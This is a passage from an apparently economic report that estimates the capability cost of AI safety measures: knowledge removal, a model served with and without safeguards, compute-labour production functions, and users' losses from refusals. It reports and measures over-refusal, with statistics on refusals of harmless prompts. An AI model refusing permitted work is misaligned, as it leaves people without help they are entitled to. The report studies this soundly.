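Whether such a loss counts as a capability cost depends on who needed the knowledge. A filter for virology might block both a terrorist and a vaccine researcher. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed with the research company AE Studio, for serving the two differently. During training, each dangerous subject goes into its own removable set of artificial neurons. One training run with four subjects yields 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of subjects kept or removed, so researchers can compare a model with and without a subject without a second training run. Removing subjects this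 way worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, up to 5 billion weights. But the researchers measured only how well the models predict text. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

Developers can add text to training data as well as remove it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic documents to improve a model's behaviour, with a marginal effect on general capability. It also counts the difficulty of building a safety measure into a training pipeline as part of the safety tax. That work takes engineers' time, which benchmarks don't measure.

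### A frontier model with and without its filters

The public rarely sees results for a frontier model both with and without its safeguards, but in June 2026 Anthropic released the same model weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that hand queries on some topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, for selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has some of these safeguards lifted. In the system card, a document about the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the safeguards do not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do.

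The loss in capability therefore depends on how often the safety rules trigger a fallback to a weaker model. Anthropic put this at less than 5 percent of sessions on average. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, and its fallback rate on the ProgramBench test was 100 percent. Suppose the weaker model scores 10 points lower. If 5 percent of sessions fall back, the average loss is half a point per session, but someone whose work resembles ProgramBench loses all 10.

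Comparing these two models shows only the effect of the filters. Any safety training that changed the weights affected both versions equally, so the difference between them does not include the training's effect on capability.

### Small losses, small models

A comparison can find "no significant drop" even when the model has lost capability that matters. A score of 59 percent on GPQA's 198 questions has a 95 percent margin of error of about seven points. Testing two versions of a model on the same questions narrows the margin for their difference, but losing a quarter of the training compute might lower a score by only one or two points. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks no longer separated the top models well. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical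 tests to compare results.

Most of the experiments used open models with fewer than 35 billion weights, and the loss of capability may change with size. Canale reports that in one early series, training on human feedback lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion weights and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. If that pattern held generally, experiments on small models would overstate the loss in frontier models.

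Estimates based on the compute needed to make a model safe could mislead in the other direction. Canale analysed public data on text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion weights, which researchers had trained to withstand attacks. The compute needed to get the attack success rate below 10 percent grew as the number of weights, N, to the power 0.60. Pretraining compute grew in proportion to N, so the compute needed for defence fell from about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute to 0.03 percent as models got larger.

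Canale also proves that such a trend can steepen. Suppose that reaching a safety target requires

0.9 × N^0.5 + 0.1 × N^1.2

units of compute, with N now in billions. Around N = 1, this grows roughly as N^0.57. Someone who extended that trend to N = 100 would predict 14 units, but the true figure is 34, because the faster-growing term has taken over. Nobody knows whether real safety work has this shape. In Canale's own tests on models from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the compute needed to correct false answers and risky attitudes grew more slowly than model size over the whole range, but the growth rate rose towards the larger sizes.

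### Inputs for a structural model

Experiments of this kind can supply the following inputs, each for the methods and models that someone has actually tested.

| Input | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Capability lost at a given level of safety, for each method | Train copies of one model by several methods and test them all |
| Compute used by the measure itself | Meter the filter, the screening or the extra training |
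| Compute that a loss is worth | Find how much less compute gives an untreated model the same score |
| Change in these costs with model size | Repeat the same method at many sizes |
| Share of harmless requests refused or diverted | Send both versions the same sample of requests |

None of the published experiments tests anything like the 25 percent rule, which takes compute away from the developer without changing its training methods. The developer in the running example, whose capability compute falls by 21 percent, could partly test the rule by training one model with the usual compute and another with 21 percent less. The difference in capability between the two models would show the effect of a smaller training run, but not the effect of researchers running fewer experiments and finding fewer improvements.

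The test would also fix in advance how the developer divides its compute, although in practice the developer decides this. It also couldn't measure how rivals and chip prices would respond to the rule, because no laboratory can recreate the chip market without it.

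## Estimating how developers turn compute and labour into capability

A developer that loses compute can hire more researchers or have its current ones choose their experiments more carefully. The capability cost of the 25 percent rule depends partly on how well this makes up for the lost compute. The loss may have little effect if a good researcher can learn from one experiment what used to take three. But if nobody can trust an idea until it has been tested in a large run, extra researchers will mostly be waiting for compute.

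Economists describe such possibilities with a production function, an equation that links inputs to output. Here the inputs are research compute, K, and human labour, H, and the output is research effort, F, meaning the amount of useful research that gets done. The usual choice is the function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^s + (1 − γ)H^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight on compute, γ, is between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0 the scarcer input limits output, so extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra compute. Economists call the inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

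Take a developer with one unit of each input and equal weights (γ = 0.5). Hold its labour and the compute for training its models fixed, and halve its research compute. At σ = 2.58, s is 0.612 and research effort becomes

[0.5 × 0.5^0.612 + 0.5]^(1/0.612) = 0.73,

a loss of 27 percent. At σ = 0 the loss is 50 percent. The table adds other elasticities, and the 21 percent cut in capability compute from the running example.

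| Elasticity σ | Effort lost if research compute halves | Effort lost if it falls by 21 percent | Extra researchers needed to make up for the 21 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 27% | 11% | 23% |
| 1 | 29% | 11% | 27% |
| 0.61 | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 13% | No number is enough |
| 0 | 50% | 21% | No number is enough |

For a 21 percent cut in compute, the elasticity hardly matters unless it is close to zero. The weight on compute matters more, since raising γ from a half to two thirds at σ = 1 increases the loss from 11 to 15 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find this weight from a developer's accounts. If the developer minimises its costs, a 1 percent change in compute changes research effort by 1 percent times compute's share of research spending. The paper cites an estimate that about a third of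 the cost of training models went to researchers' pay, which would put compute's share nearer two thirds than a half. The elasticity becomes decisive when the developer tries to make up the loss by hiring, as the last column shows.

### From cost minimisation to a regression

Economists can't observe research effort directly, so they can't simply fit the equation to data. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, inferred σ from what developers buy. They wanted to know whether a shortage of compute would stop AI from rapidly speeding up its own development, but the effect of a safety rule also depends on how easily developers can substitute between compute and labour.

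Suppose a developer has decided how much research effort it wants and looks for the cheapest way to get it. It pays a wage w for each worker and a price r for each unit of compute, so it minimises

wH + rK, subject to F(K, H) = the chosen effort.

At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on labour adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on compute. If it didn't, the developer could save money by moving a dollar from one to the other. The extra effort from one more worker, divided by the extra effort from one more unit of compute, must therefore equal w/r. For this production function, that condition is

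((1 − γ)/γ) × (K/H)^(1/σ) = w/r.

Solving for compute per worker gives

K/H = (γ/(1 − γ))^σ × (w/r)^σ,

and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/H) = σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) + σ ln(w/r).

The first term on the right is a constant, so if we plot the log of compute per worker against the log of the wage relative to the compute price, the slope of the line is σ. When the price of compute halves relative to wages, a developer with an elasticity of zero keeps the same amount of compute per worker, while one with an elasticity of 2.58 uses about six times as much.

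This "compute version" has a weakness. Testing an idea for a very large model may require a very large experiment, so a fixed amount of research compute buys fewer useful tests as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated an "experiments version", in which K gives way to the number of experiments a developer can run near the size of its best models,

E = xK/T.

T is the compute used to train the models themselves, and x measures how far small experiments can stand in for large ones. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. An experiment now costs rT/x, and the same derivation leads to

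ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T.

### Four developers over eleven years

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation is one firm in one year. The regressions use 27 firm-years, but the years the paper lists for each firm add up to 25.

| Variable | Source or assumption |
|---|---|
| Labour, H | Headcounts from the data company PitchBook, which include staff who do no research |
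| Training compute, T | Estimates for each model, added up by year; the previous year's figure if a firm released no major model |
| Research compute, K | One third of T, for every firm in every year |
| Wage, w | Financial statements of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports |
| Compute price, r | Cloud rental prices, per unit of computation, for the chips each firm probably used |

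Some of these errors are harmless. Each firm has its own constant in the regression, so counting cooks and lawyers as researchers doesn't change the slope as long as their share of the staff stays the same. Likewise, the ratio of research to training compute could be five instead of one third without affecting σ, as long as it was five every year.

The one-third ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI describes the underlying figures as $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research figure spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes two years, which makes research spending $2 billion and the ratio two thirds. It adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two categories.

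Later evidence suggests a very different ratio. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs for released models. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, and more recently 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. If everything else counts as research, these companies spent three to nine times as much on research compute as on final training. The margins of error are wide, but because the ratio differs this much between companies, it may well have changed within them too.

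Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58 with the compute version and −0.10 with the experiments version. They then changed the sample and how they calculated compute prices.

| Data | Compute version | Experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

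The theory rules out a negative elasticity, because a developer that minimises costs never responds to cheaper experiments by running fewer of them per worker. But −0.10 is close enough to zero that chance could explain the difference. With standard errors that allow for guesswork in the data (0.66 for the compute version and 0.42 for the experiments version), the 95 percent intervals are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. The two estimates also stay far apart (2.77 and 0.13) when local wages are used as an instrument to address simultaneity, since compute use and relative prices may influence each other.

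Whitfill and Wu write that compute and labour are substitutes in every test they tried of the compute version. But their own estimate using different compute prices is 0.89, slightly below the cutoff of one for substitutes.

### Why the same data support both elasticities

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and developers bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Buyers respond this way when one good can easily replace another. But models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so experiments near the frontier became more expensive. Developers still spent a larger share of their money on experiments, as buyers do with something they can't replace.

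An invented history shows how far apart the two readings can be. Suppose wages stay the same, compute falls to a tenth of its old price, staff grows tenfold, and research and training compute both grow a thousandfold. Compute per worker has then risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold fall in price, so the compute version gives

σ = log 100 / log 10 = 2.

Each experiment now uses 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. The number of experiments hasn't changed, but the staff has grown, so experiments per worker have fallen to a tenth. The experiments version gives

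σ = log 10 / log 100 = 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the compute version. If it were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it changes the estimate completely. However, they calculated research compute from training compute, which weakens this test. Any error in training compute appears on both sides of the equation, and that alone could pull the estimate of σ towards zero. Calculating one from the other also explains much of why the experiments version fits so well, accounting for 98 percent of the variation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge the problem in a footnote. A constant ratio of research to training compute means a constant number of experiments, so their estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true number changed.

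More regressions on the same data are unlikely to settle which version is right, because that depends on how AI research works, particularly on whether a method that helps a small model also helps a large one. Josephson, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, treats this as a crux in the debate about rapid AI progress. If researchers have been getting better at predicting large models from small ones, x has risen over time, and the experiments version, which holds x constant, is also wrong.

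### What the elasticities imply for the rule

The experiments version can predict a smaller loss than the compute version, although it looks more pessimistic. Suppose the developer in the running example applies the 21 percent cut to both research and training compute. In the experiments version, the ratio K/T stays the same, so the developer can run as many experiments as before relative to the size of its models, and research effort doesn't fall. Capability falls only because the models are smaller. In the compute version, the same decision reduces research effort by 11 percent and also makes the models smaller. If the developer protects its training runs and cuts only research compute, the experiments version predicts the larger fall in research effort, 21 percent with σ = 0, compared with 11 percent in the compute version with σ = 2.58.

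To get from research effort to capability, Whitfill and Wu use a second equation,

dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ.

A is the quality of the developer's algorithms, and θ sets the overall pace of improvement. If λ is below one, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If φ is below one, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

When φ is below one, a lasting cut in research effort need not slow progress forever. The developer falls behind at first, but it also has easier improvements left to find, and eventually it trails its old path by a fixed amount of time. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their rough calibration that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. On those figures, a permanent 21 percent cut in research compute alone leads to a delay of

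ln(1/0.892) / ln 3 = 0.10 years,

or about 1.2 months, at an elasticity of 2.58. At zero it is about 2.6 months. Both figures assume equal weights and the same hiring as without the rule.

### When AI does part of the research

The derivation treats all research labour as human. Whitfill and Wu consider this "very defensible" up to 2023 and borderline for 2024, but by autumn 2026 it was plainly false.

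Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the method: the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far AI had taken over each.

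OpenAI measured how often its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, succeeded at research tasks. They completed 46 percent of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

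None of these percentages can go straight into the production function as a quantity of labour. OpenAI also counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents ran, and an agent can run all day without discovering anything. The company's research labour would be about four times its human staff only if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's. Spending data would be more useful, because economists can infer the weights in the production function from cost shares. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does compare the use of agents with the cost of human labour.

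The best outside evidence on the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and that it is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If both estimates are right, AI adds about 80 percent to the old pace of improvement. METR's estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't use it to estimate a new production function.

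The regression estimates σ from how developers respond when the price of research labour changes relative to the price of experiments. Using AI systems as researchers undermines this method because they also run on compute. If a day of AI research takes c units of compute at price r, it costs c times r. When chips get cheaper, AI labour and experiments get cheaper in the same proportion, so their relative price doesn't change.

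The 25 percent rule may also reduce research effort more when AI does some of the research, because a developer that gives up compute may lose AI labour as well as experiments. Suppose AI supplies a quarter of the research labour, and the rule removes 21 percent of both the compute that AI runs on and the compute for experiments. Research effort then falls by 13 to 14 percent at elasticities between 0.61 and 2.58, compared with 11 to 12 percent with an all-human staff. If AI supplied all the labour, research effort would fall by 21 percent at any elasticity, because both inputs would shrink by the same proportion.

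Tadepalli models automation as a change in the weights themselves. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do and X the amount of AI labour that the available compute can supply. Research effort is then

[α^(1/σ) X^s + (1 − α)^(1/σ) H^s]^(1/s),

as long as there is enough compute to go round the automated tasks. At σ = 0.61, a rise in α from a quarter to a half makes the weight on compute about six times as large relative to the weight on labour. Whitfill and Wu's equation has a single γ for the whole period from 2014 to 2024. Even if their estimate was right for those years, it could be wrong for a rule that takes effect in 2027, because the technology of research has changed in the meantime.

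AI's role in research also creates a feedback loop. A developer that falls behind has weaker AI to help with its research, which puts it further behind. Cunningham and colleagues estimate very roughly that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 9 percent. At 15 percent, progress would accelerate by itself without any growth in compute or staff. In their model, an initial loss of algorithmic efficiency therefore causes a further loss about 9/15, or 0.6, times as large, which causes another, and so on. The total comes to

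1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5

times the initial loss. That would stretch the delay of 1.2 months to about three. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9 percent has been rising, so an estimate of the rule's cost that ignores the loop will get worse with time.

### Newer values for the elasticity

Later models mostly take their elasticity from earlier work. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, reviewed the evidence in September 2026. The 2025 estimates were the only ones they listed for labour and experimental compute, and they called the findings "inconclusive". A month later, Tadepalli used 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, taken from an earlier model of AI and the economy. This elasticity is for the compute that runs AI researchers, and Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

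The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding labour and experiment compute as slight complements, with a median value equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.87. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a value equivalent to 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.61, unlimited labour would only triple research effort. The choice of elasticity therefore matters a lot for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but little for the 25 percent rule, because a 21 percent cut in research compute reduces effort by 11 percent at 0.83 and 12 percent at 0.61.

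A developer could produce much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they propose two cheaper substitutes. The developer could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

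The question about doubling both compute and labour shows how much progress a team gets from doubling its total research effort, which helps in interpreting the other two answers. With balanced inputs and equal weights, doubling compute alone raises research effort by 47 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, by 41 percent if it is one, and not at all if it is zero. Managers' guesses could probably rule out zero but are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish one from 2.58. For a safety rule, the survey should also ask what a team would do with a fifth less compute, since a team that has no use for twice the compute could still be badly hurt by losing some.

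## Estimating what users lose

A developer pays for compute and researchers partly with customers' money, so a safety requirement that drives customers away can reduce capability even if it doesn't change how the developer trains its models. Customers may use a model less because it refuses their requests, takes longer to reply or gives weaker answers. At first, the drop in use can help research. If a developer uses 60 of its 100 units of compute to serve customers and they send 5 percent fewer requests, 3 units become free for experiments. Research suffers later, when the developer has less revenue and orders fewer chips. What users lose is also a harm in itself, even if it never affects anyone's compute.

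### Picking the best option

Economists usually estimate such losses with a discrete-choice model, in which each user picks the option with the highest utility. Suppose that user i gets utility

Uᵢⱼ = δⱼ + εᵢⱼ

from AI model j. Here δⱼ is the model's average value to users, and εᵢⱼ is a random term for whatever makes it better or worse for this user and this request. Users can also do without AI, an option with an average value of zero. If the random terms are independent and follow what statisticians call a type-1 extreme value distribution, the share of users who choose model j is

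exp(δⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(δₖ)).

This is the logit model. It also gives a simple formula for consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it:

average surplus = ln(1 + Σₖ exp(δₖ)).

If model A has a value of 2 and model B has a value of 1, A gets 66.5 percent of users, B gets 24.5 percent, and 9 percent use neither. The average surplus is 2.41, and it would fall to 1.31 if A disappeared. Both surplus figures are in units of utility, which have no natural size. To convert them into dollars, an economist needs data on how users respond to prices.

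### Votes between anonymous models

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) estimates a richer version of this model with data from LMArena, a public website that compares AI models. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models chosen at random. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. The data contain 241,768 comparisons from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, and the main estimates use 85,257 of them.

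In Caoui's model, the value of an answer depends on the AI model's capabilities and on the answer's style, such as its length, tone and use of tables. The importance of each feature varies by user and by prompt. To allow for this, Caoui represents the meaning of each prompt as a list of 3,072 numbers and condenses the list into the three numbers that best predict which features voters reward. A table can then count for more in an answer to a factual question than in a piece of creative writing.

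The first step of the estimation finds the values that best explain the votes, including an average value for each of 70 AI models. The second relates those averages to the models' capabilities. Ten more points on a 100-point index of benchmark scores raise a model's value by 0.34. Among models with the same score, reasoning models are worth 0.37 less, probably because they are slow, although the data don't include response times. A reasoning model therefore needs about 11 extra points to match the value of a non-reasoning model.

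Caoui then calculated the surplus from the models on the market in July 2024 and July 2025, using the mix of topics that people bring to ChatGPT. The calculation covers two extremes: users who pick the best model for every prompt, and users who stay with one company.

| | Best model for each prompt | One company for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus in July 2024 | 4.60 | 3.38 |
| Surplus in July 2025 with the answer style of 2024 | 5.66 | 4.43 |
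| Surplus in July 2025 | 6.35 | 5.21 |
| Total rise | 38% | 54% |
| Share of the rise due to intelligence | 61% | 58% |

The second row excludes improvements in style, so Caoui attributes the increase between the first row and the second to intelligence. For users who pick the best model each time, intelligence's share was 71 percent in coding and 56 percent in practical guidance.

The intelligence share is probably too high, because it includes the effect of having more AI models to choose from. Caoui's list has 11 models for 2024 and 22 for 2025. In a logit model, adding an exact copy of every 2024 model would raise the surplus by ln 2, or 0.69, which is about 40 percent of the total rise of 1.75. The surplus rises because each copy gets its own random term and so another chance to be someone's favourite. For the same reason, the formula would show a substantial loss if a safety rule led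 a developer to cancel a model nearly identical to one already on sale.

### What random pairing identifies

Ordinary usage data don't separate a model's quality from the kinds of people who choose it. If programmers prefer one model and novelists another, each model's popularity partly reflects what its users ask for. On LMArena, two models answer the same prompt from the same person, who doesn't know which companies made them. The votes therefore measure which answers people prefer, without bias from brand loyalty or users' choice of model.

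Random pairing also helps reveal differences in taste. Suppose a large, slow model wins 60 percent of its comparisons against a small, fast one and 60 percent against another large, slow one. If everyone had the same tastes, a small improvement to the first model would raise both win rates equally, so if one rises more than the other, tastes must differ.

But the second step of the estimation compares 70 models that differ in many ways besides intelligence, so the 0.34 may include the effect of other qualities that tend to accompany high benchmark scores. LMArena's visitors are also unusually interested in AI and may notice differences that most people would miss, which is why Caoui regards the estimated gains as upper bounds. The site also introduced a new interface on 27 May 2025, during the second period, according to LMArena (2025), and this may have affected who voted and how.

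### The 98-dollar anchor

LMArena is free, so its votes can't show how much money a better answer is worth. Caoui therefore used a survey in which the average American user valued AI models at $98 a month in 2024. If the surplus in July 2024 is set equal to $98, the later gain is worth $37.40 a month for users who pick the best model each time and $52.90 for those who stay with one company.

These amounts depend on where zero is set on the utility scale. Caoui sets it at the point where a voter marks both answers as bad, which may not be the point where someone would be just as happy without AI. If the true zero were one unit lower, the same rise of 1.75 would be a gain of 31 percent instead of 38, worth about $31. If it were one unit higher, the gain would be 49 percent, worth about $48.

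With the original zero, we roughly estimate that if a safety rule lowered every model's score by one point on the intelligence index, the average surplus would fall by 0.034 units, or about 70 cents a month per user.

### How refusals appear in the data

Caoui's model has no variable for refusals. It classifies answers such as "I don't know" as tentative, along with answers full of "might" and "could", and a tentative tone lowers an answer's value by about 0.22. When both AI models refuse, the visitor may mark both as bad, which Caoui's model treats as choosing to do without AI.

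Outright refusals seem to cost much more than a tentative tone. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied nearly 50,000 comparisons on the same website, then called Chatbot Arena. Ordinary answers won 36 percent of the time and refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent. If we count ties as losses, this is equivalent in a simple logit model to a fall in utility of

ln(0.36/0.64) − ln(0.08/0.92) = 1.9,

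or almost nine times the penalty for a tentative tone. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, built refusals into a discrete-choice model of LMArena votes. Their users decide whether to send a risky prompt as well as which answer they prefer, so the model can predict how a change in refusal policy would shift market shares.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used conversation logs to study whether people stop using a model that refuses, which votes don't show. AI models write with some randomness, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. The logs therefore contain something close to an experiment. In 7 of the 13 samples with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

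A simple comparison would have exaggerated some of these losses. Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for the prompts, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the answer. The effect also depends on who the users are. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the chance that a user continued by 7.6 points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. Every prompt in the analysis showed at least a slight sign of risk, so people who get a refusal to a harmless request may react differently.

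People's preferences may also be a poor guide to what is good for them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. Participants liked the correct answers best, but preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false ones as less accurate. The refusals cited a lack of knowledge, not danger. If a rule made a model admit ignorance instead of inventing an answer, an economist who relied on such preferences would record a loss to users, while a regulator might see a benefit.

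### A rule that causes 1 percent more refusals

Return to models A and B, with values of 2 and 1. Suppose a safety rule makes A refuse 1 percent of harmless prompts, and that a refusal is worth zero, the same as doing without AI. Each refusal then costs the user 2 units, close to the 1.9 from Pasch's win rates. If users can't tell in advance which prompts A will refuse, its average value falls by 0.02 to 1.98, and the surplus becomes

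ln(1 + e^1.98 + e^1) = 2.394.

Surplus falls by 0.55 percent. If the original surplus was worth $98 a month, the average user loses 54 cents a month. The table adds two variations.

| Who must follow the rule | Can users foresee refusals? | Monthly loss per user | Change in use of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | No | $0.54 | −0.7% |
| A only | Yes | $0.45 | −1.0% |
| A and B | No | $0.64 | −0.4% |

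Users who can foresee a refusal lose less because they take the prompt straight to B, but A then loses more business. If both models must follow the rule, B refuses some prompts too, so users lose more and A loses less business. A developer could therefore sincerely oppose a rule that applied only to itself but accept the same rule for the whole industry.

If A's revenue and compute both fell by 0.7 percent, and compute doubles every six months, A's capability would be delayed by less than two days. In practice, revenue depends less closely on use, because most people use free versions. Caoui cites a report that only about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users paid for a subscription.

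A few people can lose much more than the average of 54 cents. If A refused 30 percent of a virologist's harmless prompts, the same formula would give a loss of about $14.50 a month.

### How businesses respond to price and delay

Businesses often pay for each token, so their purchases can show how demand responds to price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analyses records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and purchases through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI models.

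Demirer and colleagues based their price estimates only on open models on OpenRouter. Several companies often host the same open model at different prices, so comparing those hosts keeps model quality constant. The price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1 percent, was −1.08, or −1.11 with stricter controls. It was only −0.55 without holding the model constant, because better models cost more and attract more use. Demirer and colleagues call the estimates preliminary, since prices may also respond to demand. OpenRouter's software often selects the host automatically, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than buyers.

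At an elasticity of −1.11, a host that raises its price by 10 percent sells about 10 percent fewer tokens, and its revenue falls by about 1 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about −1.5 to −0.7, so revenue might rise instead. These figures mostly measure switching between hosts. If a screening requirement raised every supplier's price by 10 percent, buyers could not avoid the increase by switching, and total use would probably fall by much less.

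The same two regressions also imply that doubling the wait for the first token lowers a host's sales by 19 percent, or by 9 percent with the stricter controls. Screening each request before the model starts to answer could cause this kind of delay.

After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while rivals such as GPT-4o lost hardly any use. This switching doesn't fit the simplest logit model, which predicts that a new model draws buyers from existing models in proportion to their market shares. If a rule had delayed the new model by three months, most of its buyers would probably have stayed with the old one, and Anthropic might have lost little revenue.

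Many businesses also don't buy the most capable models. In December 2025, about 90 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored 0.6 or less on an intelligence index, while the best model scored above 0.7. A small loss of capability at the frontier would not affect these buyers immediately, but it could affect them later, because frontier capabilities soon become cheap. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years.

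### Customers missing from the estimates

None of these studies follows users who give up after repeated refusals. Caoui calculates surplus by assuming that everyone keeps using some AI model, and Kireyev looks only at whether the user sends the next message. Nahar and colleagues found that an explanation makes people more satisfied with a refusal when refusals are rare but not when they are frequent, so the tenth refusal may do more damage than the first. Kireyev also cites research on a banking chatbot in which about 45 percent of the people who stopped using it for good did so after a single failure. If 1 percent of A's users left permanently, A would lose as much business as in the worst case in the table above.

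Some buyers may pay more for a safer model. A hospital might refuse to buy an AI system that could give patients dangerous advice, but buy it if a rule made it safer. In the example of models A and B, users would lose nothing if the rule also raised A's average value by 0.02. Neither Caoui nor Demirer and colleagues estimate what buyers would pay for safety, so a demand model built on their results would include the loss from refusals but leave out this benefit.

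The price estimates also leave out the closed models that most frontier developers sell. Prices for these models rarely change. Weighted by use, the chance of a price change in a given week was 0.9 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for open models. Large firms may also sign contracts that fix prices and quantities, so a drop in quality might not reduce a developer's revenue until those contracts come up for renewal. To estimate that loss, an economist would need the developer's records of which customers renewed and at what price, and of how the model had changed since they signed.

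## What has to be assumed to identify the cost

A quantity is identified if the data and the assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. A lot of data doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier example of two taxed firms, a thousand years of records on output and profit would still fit both firms equally well. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations.

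Suppose that two AI developers both follow the equation

yearly capability gain = productivity − 0.2 × safety share,

where the safety share is the percentage of compute that goes to safety, and productivity covers everything else, such as talent and good ideas.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (hidden from outsiders) | 20 | 26 |
| Safety share | 10 | 30 |
| Capability gain | 18 | 20 |

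Each additional point of safety share lowers capability by 0.2. An economist who sees only the last two rows might conclude that it raises capability by 0.1, because B has 20 more points of safety share and 2 more units of capability. B's productivity is also higher by 6, which adds 0.3 per point (6 ÷ 20) to the economist's estimate and hides the loss.

The last two rows are consistent with any true loss per point, c, as long as B's productivity exceeds A's by 2 + 20c. A loss of zero requires a lead of 2, and a loss of 0.5 requires a lead of 12. To choose among these values, the economist has to assume something about productivity or find a method that doesn't need such an assumption.

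### Productivity that only the developer can see

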